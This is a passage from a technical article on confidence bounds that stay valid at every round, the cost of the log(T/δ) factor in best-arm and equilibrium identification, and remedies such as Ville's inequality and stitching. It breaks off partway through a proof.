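# Confidence bounds valid at every round in best-arm and equilibrium identification, and the cost of the log(T/δ) factor

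## What goes wrong when an experiment stops as soon as its data look conclusive?

A confidence bound is a range, computed from noisy data, that contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability. The standard formulas assume that the experimenter chose the sample size before seeing any data. But many experimenters check the results along the way and would like to stop once the answer is clear. For example, a company comparing two versions of a web page watches the results as visitors arrive, and the organisers of a clinical trial meet every few months to review the results for the patients treated so far.

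An experiment that may stop at any round needs bounds that hold at all rounds at once, and these are wider than bounds for one fixed round. The simplest method divides the permitted error probability δ among the T rounds, which turns a log(1/δ) in the formula into log(T/δ). Statisticians, bandit theorists and game theorists have studied how much of the extra log T is avoidable and how many samples it adds. It arises both in finding the best of several options and in finding an equilibrium of a game with noisy payoffs.

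### Finding the best arm

In the multi-armed bandit model, an experimenter faces K options, called arms. Each sample of arm a returns a random reward with a fixed but unknown mean μₐ. The aim here is to identify the arm with the highest mean. An arm's gap Δ is the highest mean minus that arm's mean.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) describes a procedure for best-arm identification by a sampling rule for choosing the next arm based on what has happened so far, a stopping rule for ending the experiment, and a recommendation rule for naming an arm at the end. The round τ at which the experiment ends is a stopping time, which means that τ is random and the decision to stop at round t may depend only on data up to round t.

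A procedure is δ-correct if it stops and names a wrong arm with probability at most δ, whatever the unknown means are. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term δ-PAC and also require the procedure to stop with probability one. Among δ-correct procedures, those with smaller sample complexity are better. Sample complexity is the number of samples taken before stopping, which Kaufmann and colleagues measure in expectation. In the fixed-budget version of the problem, the experimenter chooses the number of samples beforehand and tries to make the error probability small. The data don't affect when that experiment stops, so the trouble described below concerns the fixed-confidence version, where δ is given and the data determine the length of the experiment.

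Letting the data decide when to stop can save many samples. The number needed to tell two arms apart grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between their means, so a gap ten times as large needs about a hundredth of the samples. An experimenter who doesn't know the gap and must fix the sample size in advance has to plan for the smallest gap that would matter, and then collects all of those samples even if the actual gap is much larger.

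### Finding an equilibrium

In a matrix game, one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column at the same time. The entry where they meet is the amount that the column player pays the row player. Whatever one gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ. In every cell, one of them would rather have chosen the other action, so no cell is stable. The players can do better by randomising. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. If the row player picks row 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is p against column 1 and 1 − p against column 2. The row player can therefore guarantee the smaller of p and 1 − p, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p = 1/2. By the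 same reasoning, the column player can limit the expected payment to 1/2. This number is the value of the game, which is the most the row player can guarantee on average and the least to which the column player can limit the average payment.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In this game the only one is mixed, with both players choosing at even odds. Other games have a pure equilibrium. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, give the example of two firms that bid for a stream of customers, each with two ways of preparing a bid:

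$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&5/6\\-2/3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here row 1 and column 1 form a pure equilibrium with value 0. If the first firm moves to row 2, it gets −2/3 instead of 0, and if the second firm moves to column 2, it pays 5/6 instead of 0. These differences between entries, called the gaps of the game, determine how hard it is to recognise the equilibrium from noisy data.

The players do not see the table, so they must estimate its entries from noisy outcomes. In the model of Maiti and colleagues, when the players choose row i and column j, they observe each other's choice and one random outcome whose mean is the entry Aᵢⱼ. In the bidding game each outcome is −1, 0 or 1. Once they have estimates from enough rounds, the players want to stop and name an equilibrium. They usually cannot find an exact mixed equilibrium from finite data, because the right probabilities depend continuously on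 the payoffs. The usual target is an ε-Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. In game A, suppose the row player picks row 1 with probability 0.55 and the column player uses even odds. The column player could cut the expected payment from 0.50 to 0.45 by always choosing column 2, and the row player cannot gain by deviating, so this pair is a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.

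A weaker target, which Maiti and colleagues call an ε-good solution, requires only that the pair's expected payoff lie within ε of the game's value. Every ε-Nash equilibrium is an ε-good solution, but an ε-good solution can be far from a Nash equilibrium. If the row player in game A always chooses row 1 and the column player chooses each column with equal probability, the expected payoff equals the game's value, 1/2, but the column player could reduce it to 0 by switching to column 2.

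### A bound for one sample size

Both problems come down to estimating several unknown means from noisy samples. For a single mean μ, assume that the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian: its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Precisely, a sample X satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mu)}\le e^{\lambda^2/2}\quad\text{for every real }\lambda .$$

Normal noise with variance 1 satisfies the condition with equality. Any outcome that always lies between −1 and 1 also satisfies it, so the bidding game's outcomes do too.

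Let Sₜ be the sum of the deviations X − μ over t independent samples. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality applied to exp(λSₜ) gives

$$P(S_t\ge x)\le e^{-\lambda x}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda S_t}\le e^{-\lambda x+\lambda^2 t/2},$$

and the choice λ = x/t makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely exp(−x²/(2t)). Set this equal to δ/2, do the same for deviations in the other direction, and divide by t. The result is Hoeffding's bound for the sample mean μ̂ₜ:

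$$P\left(|\hat\mu_t-\mu|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{t}}\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

For δ = 0.05 the radius is about 2.72/√t, or 0.27 after 100 samples and 0.14 after 400.

This fixed-time bound holds for any t that does not depend on the data, regardless of what the experimenter wrote in a protocol. For a single mean, stopping when the radius first drops below 0.1 is harmless, because the radius does not depend on the data and the experiment always stops at t = 738. The bound does not cover stopping when the interval no longer contains zero, because the samples determine when that happens.

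Bandit experiments break the condition in a second way. The sampling rule samples arms that look promising more often, so even at a round fixed in advance, the number of samples from a given arm is random and depends on that arm's past rewards.

### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Suppose the experimenter computes the interval after 100 samples and again after 200. Each interval misses μ with probability at most δ, but the chance that at least one of the two misses can exceed δ. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use this pair of looks to make the point, and they locate the error in the position of the words "for all". With Cₜ for the interval at time t, a fixed-time bound promises the first of these statements and a freely stopping experiment needs the second:

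$$\text{for all }t:\;P(\mu\in C_t)\ge 1-\delta\qquad\text{versus}\qquad P(\text{for all }t:\;\mu\in C_t)\ge 1-\delta .$$

In 1969, Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the size of the difference for a test at the 5% level repeated on accumulating normal data. The test declares an effect when the usual 95% interval, of radius 1.96/√t for noise of variance 1, excludes zero. If the true effect is zero, the interval misses it whenever the test declares an effect. The middle column below gives their results as reported in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* and in Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. The figures for two looks and for unlimited looks come from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The right-hand column is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, the probability of at least one miss in k looks if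 every look used entirely new data.

| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false finding | Same, if looks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | over 99.9% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

Looking five times nearly triples the error rate, and looking a thousand times makes a false finding more likely than not. The error rate grows much more slowly than it would if the looks were independent, because each look reuses all the earlier data. The standardised means after 100 and 101 samples have a correlation of about 0.995, so the second look adds very little chance of error. The correlation falls to 0.71 only when the sample doubles from 100 to 200.

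The exact false-positive rates depend on the kind of data. For yes-or-no outcomes in matched pairs, Ludbrook gives 5.5% after 10 pairs and 22.7% after 100, well below the rates for normally distributed data. Much of the difference comes from the early looks. After five pairs, even the most lopsided result has a two-sided p-value of 1/16, so a 5% test cannot yet reject anything.

In the best-arm problem, stopping this way can raise the error probability by more than a small factor. Suppose two arms have almost equal means, and a rule samples them in pairs and stops as soon as the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. When the gap is tiny, the middle column is very nearly the chance that the rule has stopped by a given look. By symmetry, about half of those stops name the worse arm, so the chance of a wrong answer is about 19% within 100 looks and 26% within 1,000. With no limit on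 the number of looks, the rule is certain to stop, and its chance of being wrong approaches 1/2 as the gap shrinks. Since δ-correctness has to hold whatever the means are, the rule isn't δ-correct for any δ below 1/2.

Practitioners worked this way in the past and still do. Pocock describes a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed interim results. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none and 6 relied on repeated significance tests. In a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other by the fifth analysis. That difference passes a single test at the 5% level. But five analyses require a threshold of 1.58% at each one to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, and the difference does not pass at that threshold. Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

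A stricter threshold of this kind works when the experimenter knows the number of looks in advance, but it gives no protection after the last planned look. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) simulated the open-ended case in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. They drew 100,000 values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computed several kinds of 95% interval for the mean as the draws came in. They repeated this 10,000 times to track how often each kind had missed the true mean at least once by each point. For fixed-time intervals, that cumulative chance keeps growing with the number of draws, whether the intervals use the normal approximation or Hoeffding's bound, which is valid at each single sample size without any approximation.

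Waiting longer does not fix this. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running sum strays from its mean in the long run. It implies that the sample mean will infinitely often leave any band around the true mean whose width is proportional to 1/√t. Kueffner and colleagues generalize this to interval estimates of an unknown probability. For any fixed-time interval that contains the sample average and shrinks at the usual rate, there is some true probability for which, at every small enough δ, the interval has zero chance of being right at all times.

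Kueffner and colleagues also found this mistake in six published methods for statistical model checking, which uses simulated runs to estimate the probability that a system reaches some goal state. These methods recompute a fixed-time interval after each batch of runs and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Their correctness proofs fail because they allow the full error probability δ each time. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the implementations based on Hoeffding's bound reliably go wrong, because that bound is so conservative. On normal noise, a nominal 95% Hoeffding interval misses at a single look only about 0.7% of the time. This slack can hide the error for a long time, but it doesn't guarantee correctness, and a sharper interval would remove it.

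### Bounds that hold at all times at once

The remedy is to demand the second of the two statements above from the start. A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals C₁, C₂, … , each computed from the data so far, with

$$P(\mu\in C_t\text{ for all }t\ge 1)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Darling and Robbins introduced the term in 1967. Other authors use the terms "anytime" or "always-valid" intervals, and *Confidence Horizons* (2026) lists "time-uniformity" and "anytime validity" as names for the property itself.

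An experimenter reports only the interval at the stopping time τ, but requiring that interval to be right with probability at least 1 − δ under every stopping rule is equivalent to requiring all the intervals to be right simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Howard and colleagues prove this in a few lines. If the interval at time τ misses μ, then some interval in the sequence misses, which happens with probability at most δ when the whole sequence is valid. For the other direction, the proof uses the rule "stop at the first t at which Cₜ misses μ, and never stop if there is no such t". This is a legitimate stopping time because μ is a fixed number and Cₜ depends only on data up to t. Under this rule, the reported interval is wrong exactly when some interval in the sequence is wrong. So if the reported interval errs with probability at most δ under every stopping rule, the probability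 that any interval in the sequence errs is also at most δ.

Experimenters can follow that rule by accident, without knowing μ. A common rule is to stop when the interval excludes zero, and whenever the true effect is zero, this means stopping at the first miss. An experimenter who commits to one stopping rule can sometimes use narrower intervals designed for it. Howard and colleagues mention a literature on this problem but add that such a commitment is often restrictive.

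The equivalence also extends beyond stopping times to all random times, including those chosen with hindsight. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) gives the example of an experimenter who stops at τ and then asks what the estimate was at τ/2. The interval from that earlier time is still valid. For the same reason, the experimenter may intersect all the intervals so far, which can narrow the range but never widen it. Intersecting them assumes a constant mean, and Howard and colleagues warn that the intersection may end up empty if the mean drifts during the experiment.

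Confidence sequences give a simple δ-correct procedure for identifying the best arm. Each of the K arms gets its own sequence with error probability δ/K, indexed by the number of samples from that arm, so the guarantee holds however the sampling rule arrived at that number. The procedure stops when one arm's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, and it names that arm. The answer can be wrong only if at least one of the K sequences excludes its arm's true mean at some point, which happens with probability at most K · δ/K = δ.

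A 2×2 game works the same way, with δ/4 for each entry. At any round, the four intervals define a set of tables not yet ruled out. The players may stop once a single pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium of every table in that set. In the bidding game, they can name row 1 and column 1 as soon as the top-left interval lies entirely above the bottom-left interval and below the top-right interval.

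## Where does log(T/δ) come from?

Combining Hoeffding's fixed-time bound with the union bound gives a confidence sequence. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds regardless of how the events depend on each other, which matters here because the sample means at different rounds share most of their data.

### Dividing the error among T looks

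Suppose the experiment runs for at most T rounds and the experimenter checks the results at every one of them. Write rₜ for the radius of the interval at round t, and Eₜ for the event that this interval misses the true mean μ. The simplest way to keep the total error below δ is to allow each look an error of δ/T:

$$P(E_1\text{ or }E_2\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }E_T)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(E_t)\le T\cdot\frac{\delta}{T}=\delta .$$

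It remains to find the radius that achieves this. Hoeffding's bound for a single look is P(Eₜ) ≤ 2exp(−trₜ²/2). Set the right-hand side equal to δ/T and solve:

$$2e^{-t r_t^2/2}=\frac{\delta}{T}\;\Longrightarrow\;\frac{t r_t^2}{2}=\ln\frac{2T}{\delta}\;\Longrightarrow\;r_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2T/\delta)}{t}} .$$

The fixed-time radius had ln(2/δ) in the same place, so the only change is the T inside the logarithm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a one-sided version of this result for outcomes between two known limits. Its logarithm is log(T/δ), without the 2, because the 2 comes from bounding the error in both directions.

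The radius grows slowly with T because T appears only inside a logarithm. For δ = 0.05, the radius is 2.72/√t with one look, 4.60/√t with a thousand and 5.92/√t with a million. The T in the formula counts looks, so an experimenter who checks only every hundredth round can replace it with T/100.

With K arms there are KT intervals to protect, one for each arm and each sample size. Each gets an error of δ/(KT), and the same steps give

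$$r_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2KT/\delta)}{t}},$$

where t is now the number of samples from the arm in question.

### An experiment with no last round

Equal shares don't work when the experiment has no fixed horizon, because infinitely many equal shares add up to infinity, however small each one is. The shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The usual choice is

$$\delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2},$$

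which adds up to exactly δ because the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6. Dividing δₜ among K arms and solving for the radius as before gives

$$r_t=\sqrt{\frac{2}{t}\ln\frac{\pi^2Kt^2}{3\delta}} .$$

The formula now has t² in place of T, so the logarithm contains 2 ln t instead of ln T.

This schedule is old and still common. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, describe a best-arm procedure from 2002 that already uses the expression π²Kt²/(3δ). *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) gives round s a share proportional to 6/(π²s²). Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use the schedule to monitor a deployed classifier's error rate from a small number of labelled examples. Their construction is a plain union bound over every sample size, though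 they call it "stitching", a name most authors keep for a method that handles rounds in blocks.

*Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a rounder constant, with 8Kt²/δ inside the logarithm. The error probabilities then add up to (π²/24)δ, or about 41% of δ, so more than half of the permitted error goes unused. This has little effect on the bound because the constant is inside the logarithm.

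### When the number of samples is itself random

So far we have assumed that t doesn't depend on the data. In a bandit experiment, an arm's past rewards affect how many times it is sampled, so Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply directly.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives an example in which a rule samples an arm in rounds 1 and 2, samples it in round 3 only if both rewards were 0, and never samples it again. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the arm's mean is 1/2. If the rule has taken three samples, the first two rewards were 0 and the sample mean is at most 1/3. If it has taken two, at least one reward was 1 and the sample mean is at least 1/2. Given the number of samples, the rewards don't behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, because that number depends on the first two rewards. Practical rules usually do the opposite and stop sampling an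 arm that looks bad, which can leave its estimate too low after a few unlucky rewards.

The textbook's solution is to imagine that each arm comes with a tape of T cells, filled in advance with independent rewards. The jth time the rule samples an arm, it reads the jth cell of that arm's tape. The results of the experiment have the same probabilities as before. For any fixed j, the average of the first j cells is an average of j independent rewards, so Hoeffding's bound applies to it. A union bound over all j from 1 to T and all K arms then covers all KT averages. However many samples the rule takes from an arm, the sample mean is one of these averages, so its interval is valid.

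This means that log T can enter even when nobody stops early. If the sampling adapts to the rewards, this argument needs a union bound over the possible sample counts even for a single look at a fixed final round. An experimenter who also stops adaptively doesn't need a second union bound, because the KT averages on the tapes include every sample mean that can occur at any round. Karakas and colleagues use the same device with an endless tape, replacing equal shares with the 1/t² schedule.

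The argument works because each arm has one mean that never changes. Lamaakal and colleagues want to bound a classifier's error rate over a moving window of recent cases, which can differ from window to window. They therefore apply the schedule twice, first across windows and then across the possible numbers of labels within each window. The window number and the number of labels both end up squared inside the logarithm.

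### How T drops out of the sample size

The radius by itself doesn't tell the experimenter how long the experiment will take. For that, consider two arms whose means differ by Δ, each sampled t times. The experiment stops when their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Suppose that all the intervals are valid. The better arm's sample mean is at least μ₁ − rₜ, and its lower bound is another rₜ below that, so

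$$\text{lower bound of the better arm}\ge\mu_1-2r_t,\qquad\text{upper bound of the other arm}\le\mu_2+2r_t .$$

The intervals must have separated by the time 4rₜ is smaller than Δ. Karakas and colleagues prove the same condition for any number of arms. Writing L for the logarithm in the radius, so that rₜ = √(2L/t), the condition 4rₜ ≤ Δ becomes

$$t\ge\frac{32}{\Delta^2}\,L .$$

With a known horizon, L = ln(2KT/δ) is a fixed number and this is the answer, with T still in it. With the 1/t² schedule, L depends on t, so t appears on both sides. Apart from constants, the inequality to solve is

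$$t\ge\frac{c}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{t}{\delta} .$$

No elementary formula gives the exact solution, but it is easy to pin down to within a factor of two. Put a = c/Δ² and b = 1/δ, so that the condition reads t ≥ a ln(bt), and try t = 2a ln(ab). The right-hand side is then

$$a\ln\bigl(2ab\ln(ab)\bigr)=a\ln(ab)+a\ln\bigl(2\ln(ab)\bigr).$$

Since 2 ln x is less than x for every positive x, the last term is less than a ln(ab), and the condition holds. In the other direction, when the gap is small, the solution is certainly larger than a, so ln(bt) is at least ln(ab) and t has to be at least a ln(ab). The required sample size therefore lies between a ln(ab) and twice that, which makes it of order

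$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\delta} .$$

For K arms, Karakas and colleagues give the sufficient number of samples per arm as (c/Δ²) log(c′K/(δΔ²)), with unspecified constants c and c′.

The horizon term has become a logarithm of the inverse gap. The experiment lasts roughly 1/Δ² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, and the bound only has to account for the rounds up to stopping. A smaller gap means more rounds to account for. The experimenter doesn't need to know the gap, since the rule stops when the intervals separate.

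### Two arms with a gap of 0.1

In a simple example, two arms have 1-sub-Gaussian noise and means that differ by Δ = 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the experimenter samples both arms once per round. Each arm has exactly t samples after t rounds, so the horizon term in this example comes only from the experimenter's freedom to choose when to stop. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that such a two-arm experiment is a sequential test on paired samples, and they find that equal sampling is efficient in some two-arm problems.

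The experiment must stop once four times the confidence radius is at most the gap. For Δ = 0.1, this means a radius of at most 0.025, and the condition t ≥ 32L/Δ² becomes t ≥ 3,200L.

| Intervals valid at | Logarithm L | Value of L | Samples per arm that guarantee a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned look | ln(4/δ) | 4.38 | 14,000 |
| Every round up to T = 100,000 | ln(4T/δ) | 15.89 | 51,000 |
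| Every round, without limit (1/t² schedule) | ln(2π²t²/(3δ)) | 27.66 | 88,500 |

The last row takes a few iterations because L depends on t. If we start from t = 6,400 and repeatedly replace t with 3,200 L, we get 71,700, 87,200 and 88,400, and t settles at about 88,500.

Making the bounds hold at every round up to 100,000 multiplies the sample size by 3.6, and making them hold at every round with no fixed horizon multiplies it by 6.3. These figures are for the worst case, where each sample mean is off by the full radius of its interval in the direction that narrows the gap. On a typical run, the sample means are close to the true means, and the intervals separate once the gap exceeds about two radii. With a horizon of 100,000, this takes roughly 12,700 samples per arm.

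The 14,000 samples for one look are also more than an experimenter needs if the gap is already known. They ensure that a single look finds the two intervals apart, but an experimenter who knows the gap can just name the arm with the higher sample mean. For that, the two radii only have to fit inside the gap. Jamieson calculates in *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits* that this takes (8/Δ²) ln(4/δ) samples, or about 3,500 per arm here. When the gap is unknown, nobody can say in advance that 3,500 samples will be enough.

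The 1/t² schedule does badly here because it assigns most of the permitted error to the earliest samples, which has little to do with the missing horizon. The first sample gets 61% of the error and the first ten get 94%. After ten samples per arm the radius is still about 1.4, far too wide to detect a gap of 0.1, so the protection is almost useless at that stage. By the time the experiment is likely to stop, the shares are tiny. Equal shares over a known horizon would need fewer than 88,500 samples per arm even if that horizon were ten billion rounds. An experimenter without a natural end date could therefore choose an extremely distant one and do better than with the 1/t² schedule.

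A schedule that shrinks more slowly also helps. Jamieson and Nowak list a later best-arm procedure whose bound has t^1.1 where the schedule above has t². The sum of 1/t^1.1 over all rounds is still finite, about 10.6, and with shares proportional to 1/t^1.1 the two-arm example needs about 60,300 samples per arm.

### A fixed addition to the logarithm

People often speak of the "log(T/δ) factor", because this logarithm multiplies 1/Δ² in the sample size. But the horizon enters it by addition:

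$$\ln\frac{4T}{\delta}=\ln T+\ln\frac{4}{\delta} .$$

For T = 100,000, ln T is 11.5, which adds 3,200 × 11.5, or about 36,800, samples per arm in the two-arm example, whatever δ is. The relative increase shrinks as δ gets smaller. At δ = 0.05, one planned look needs 14,000 samples per arm, so the addition more than triples the total. At δ = 10⁻⁶, one planned look needs 48,600 samples per arm, and the addition raises this to 85,500, an increase of 76%. At δ = 10⁻²⁰, the increase is 24%.

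The same property means that a cautious choice of T requires only slightly more samples. Someone who knew the gap could cut the horizon from 100,000 to about 48,600, the smallest value that still guarantees a stop. Roughly halving the horizon would lower the requirement from 50,900 samples per arm to 48,600, a reduction of less than 5%.

### Why the union bound over time is wasteful

The union bound adds the error probabilities as if no two errors ever happened in the same experiment. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) splits δ equally over the rounds and over the several lower bounds computed in each round, and remarks that nothing better is possible in the worst case. An adversary can construct a distribution under which the errors never coincide, so the probability of at least one error equals the sum of their probabilities.

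Running averages are far from this worst case. In the two-arm example, the mean of 50,001 samples typically differs from the mean of the first 50,000 by about 0.00002, while the radius is 0.025. If the interval misses the true mean at round 50,000, it will almost certainly miss it at round 50,001 too, and probably for many rounds after that. The union bound counts each of these misses as a separate error, although they all come from one unlucky stretch of data.

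Most of the permitted error goes unused. Suppose the noise is normal and the two intervals split a permitted error of 5% equally over 100,000 rounds. Treating the running sums as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, gives a chance of about 6 in a million that either interval ever misses. The permitted error is nearly 8,000 times as large. Slack in Hoeffding's bound at each round accounts for a factor of about 15, and counting overlapping errors separately accounts for the remaining factor of more than 500. Since the sample size depends on the logarithm of the error, this excess makes up about 9 of the 15.9 units in L.

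The union bound over arms, by contrast, is nearly tight because the two arms' samples are independent. If each arm has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of at least one error is 4.94%, and the union bound gives 5%.

*lil' UCB* (Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues, 2013) and other papers avoid "naive union bounds over time" by stitching, which bounds whole blocks of rounds together. The method of mixtures needs no union bound over time. Blocks can be long because sample means stay strongly correlated until the sample has roughly doubled. Karakas and colleagues check their intervals only after 1, 3, 7, 15, … samples per arm, even though their bound covers every sample size in between. A sample doubles only about 17 times as it grows from 1 to 100,000, and the logarithm of 17 is 2.8, compared with 11.5 for the logarithm of 100,000.

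## How can the same guarantee be had with fewer samples?

One can directly bound the chance that a running sum ever leaves its permitted range, rather than adding up the errors of single rounds. This relies on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Stitching applies the inequality to blocks of rounds, while the method of mixtures applies it once to a weighted average. In the example with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the union bound with a horizon of 100,000 guarantees a stop after about 51,000 samples per arm. The best-tuned of these methods needs about 17,400 and doesn't require a horizon.

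### One bound for the whole path

As before, Sₜ is the sum of the deviations X − μ over the first t samples from one arm. Fix a number λ and define

$$M_t(\lambda)=\exp\left(\lambda S_t-\frac{\lambda^2t}{2}\right),\qquad M_0(\lambda)=1 .$$

Each new sample X multiplies this quantity by exp(λ(X − μ) − λ²/2). By the sub-Gaussian condition, that factor has expected value at most 1, whatever the earlier samples were. The quantity is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair or unfavorable game.

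Markov's inequality shows that, at any one round, the gambler has 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. Ville's inequality extends this to all rounds together. For any supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero,

$$P\left(M_t\ge\frac1\delta\text{ for some }t\ge 0\right)\le\delta .$$

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) points out that this result is strictly stronger than Markov's, since the right-hand side is the same as for a single round. To prove the result, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/δ, or at round N if that hasn't happened by then. By the optional stopping theorem, choosing when to stop can't make such a game profitable, so the expected amount at the end is at most 1. Let p be the probability that the gambler has reached 1/δ by round N. The expected amount is at least p/δ, because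 the money is never negative in the other cases, so p ≤ δ. This holds for every N, and letting N grow gives the claim.

Taking logarithms turns the inequality into a statement about the sum. For λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$S_t<\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda t}{2}\quad\text{for all }t .$$

The boundary is a straight line in t. With λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/m), its height at round m is √(2m ln(1/δ)), which is Hoeffding's fixed-time bound for m samples. Choosing λ for one sample size therefore makes the bound valid at every other round without loosening it at that size. In the two-arm example, lines chosen for 14,000 samples guarantee a stop by 14,000, just as one planned look does, but the experimenter can check at every round and often stop sooner.

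However, the line gives a loose bound far from the round it was aimed at. Dividing by t gives a radius of ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ/2, which never falls below λ/2. In the example that floor is 0.0125, so if the gap were less than 0.025, the intervals would typically never separate. Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, work through the same construction for coin tosses and call this floor its main drawback. The extra samples are therefore needed because the gap is unknown, since an experimenter who knew it could aim the line at the right round and check the intervals often without needing more samples.

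A missed aim is cheap as long as it is small. The line aimed at m exceeds Hoeffding's fixed-time bound at t by the factor

$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac tm}+\sqrt{\frac mt}\right),$$

which is 1.06 if t is twice or half of m, 1.25 if it is four times m, and about 5 if it is a hundred times m. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) uses Ville's inequality to recover a long list of older results, including bounds by Bernstein, Hoeffding and Freedman. To cover all sample sizes well, one has to combine many values of λ, and stitching and mixtures are two ways of doing so.

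### Stitching: a union bound over blocks

Stitching divides time into blocks, each longer than the last by a constant factor, bounds each block as a whole, and applies the union bound only to the blocks. About log T blocks fit before a horizon T. If they share the error equally, each gets δ/log T, and the logarithm in the radius becomes

$$\ln\frac{\log T}{\delta}=\ln\log T+\ln\frac1\delta .$$

Raising the horizon from 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ rounds doubles the number of blocks, which adds 0.7 to this logarithm. The same increase would add 11.5 to the logarithm in the union bound over rounds.

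The classical proof of the law of the iterated logarithm already uses such blocks. Darling and Robbins turned the idea into bounds for finite samples in 1967. The version by Jamieson and colleagues has a proof that needs only two standard inequalities. One is Hoeffding's bound at a single time, and the other is Hoeffding's maximal inequality:

$$P(S_t\ge x\text{ for some }t\le m)\le e^{-x^2/(2m)} .$$

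This bound follows from Ville's inequality. If λ = x/m and Sₜ reaches x at some t ≤ m, then Mₜ is at least exp(x²/m − x²t/(2m²)), which is at least exp(x²/(2m)). By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most exp(−x²/(2m)). Again, the bound for all times up to m is no larger than the bound for time m alone.

Jamieson and colleagues' lemma has two parameters: ε between 0 and 1, which sets how fast the blocks grow, and a small number ω, which sets the error. For noise of scale 1, it states that

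$$S_t\le(1+\sqrt\varepsilon)\sqrt{2(1+\varepsilon)\,t\,\ln\frac{\ln((1+\varepsilon)t)}{\omega}}\quad\text{for all }t\ge1$$

except with probability at most

$$\left(1+\frac2\varepsilon\right)\left(\frac{\omega}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}\right)^{1+\varepsilon},$$

provided that ω < ln(1+ε)/e. For the proof, define checkpoints by u₀ = 1 and uₖ₊₁ = (1+ε)uₖ, rounded up to a whole number, and write

$$\psi(x)=\sqrt{2x\ln\frac{\ln x}{\omega}} .$$

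Start with the checkpoints themselves. Hoeffding's bound at time uₖ gives

$$P\left(S_{u_k}\ge\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}\,\psi(u_k)\right)\le\left(\frac{\omega}{\ln u_k}\right)^{1+\varepsilon}\le\left(\frac{\omega}{k\ln(1+\varepsilon)}\right)^{1+\varepsilon},$$

where the last step uses uₖ ≥ (1+ε)ᵏ. The sum of 1/k^(1+ε) over all k ≥ 1 is at most 1 + 1/ε, so the union bound over the checkpoints converges.

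Between two checkpoints, the sum can climb further. The rounds strictly between uₖ and uₖ₊₁ number at most εuₖ, and uₖ₊₁ is at least (1+ε)uₖ. The maximal inequality, applied to the increments after uₖ with x = √ε ψ(uₖ₊₁), therefore gives

$$P\left(S_t-S_{u_k}\ge\sqrt\varepsilon\,\psi(u_{k+1})\text{ for some }t\text{ in between}\right)\le\left(\frac{\omega}{(k+1)\ln(1+\varepsilon)}\right)^{1+\varepsilon}.$$

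There are no rounds between u₀ = 1 and u₁ = 2, so this sum starts at k = 1 and adds at most 1/ε. Together the two sums give the factor 1 + 2/ε.

If none of these events happens, then for any t after uₖ and up to uₖ₊₁,

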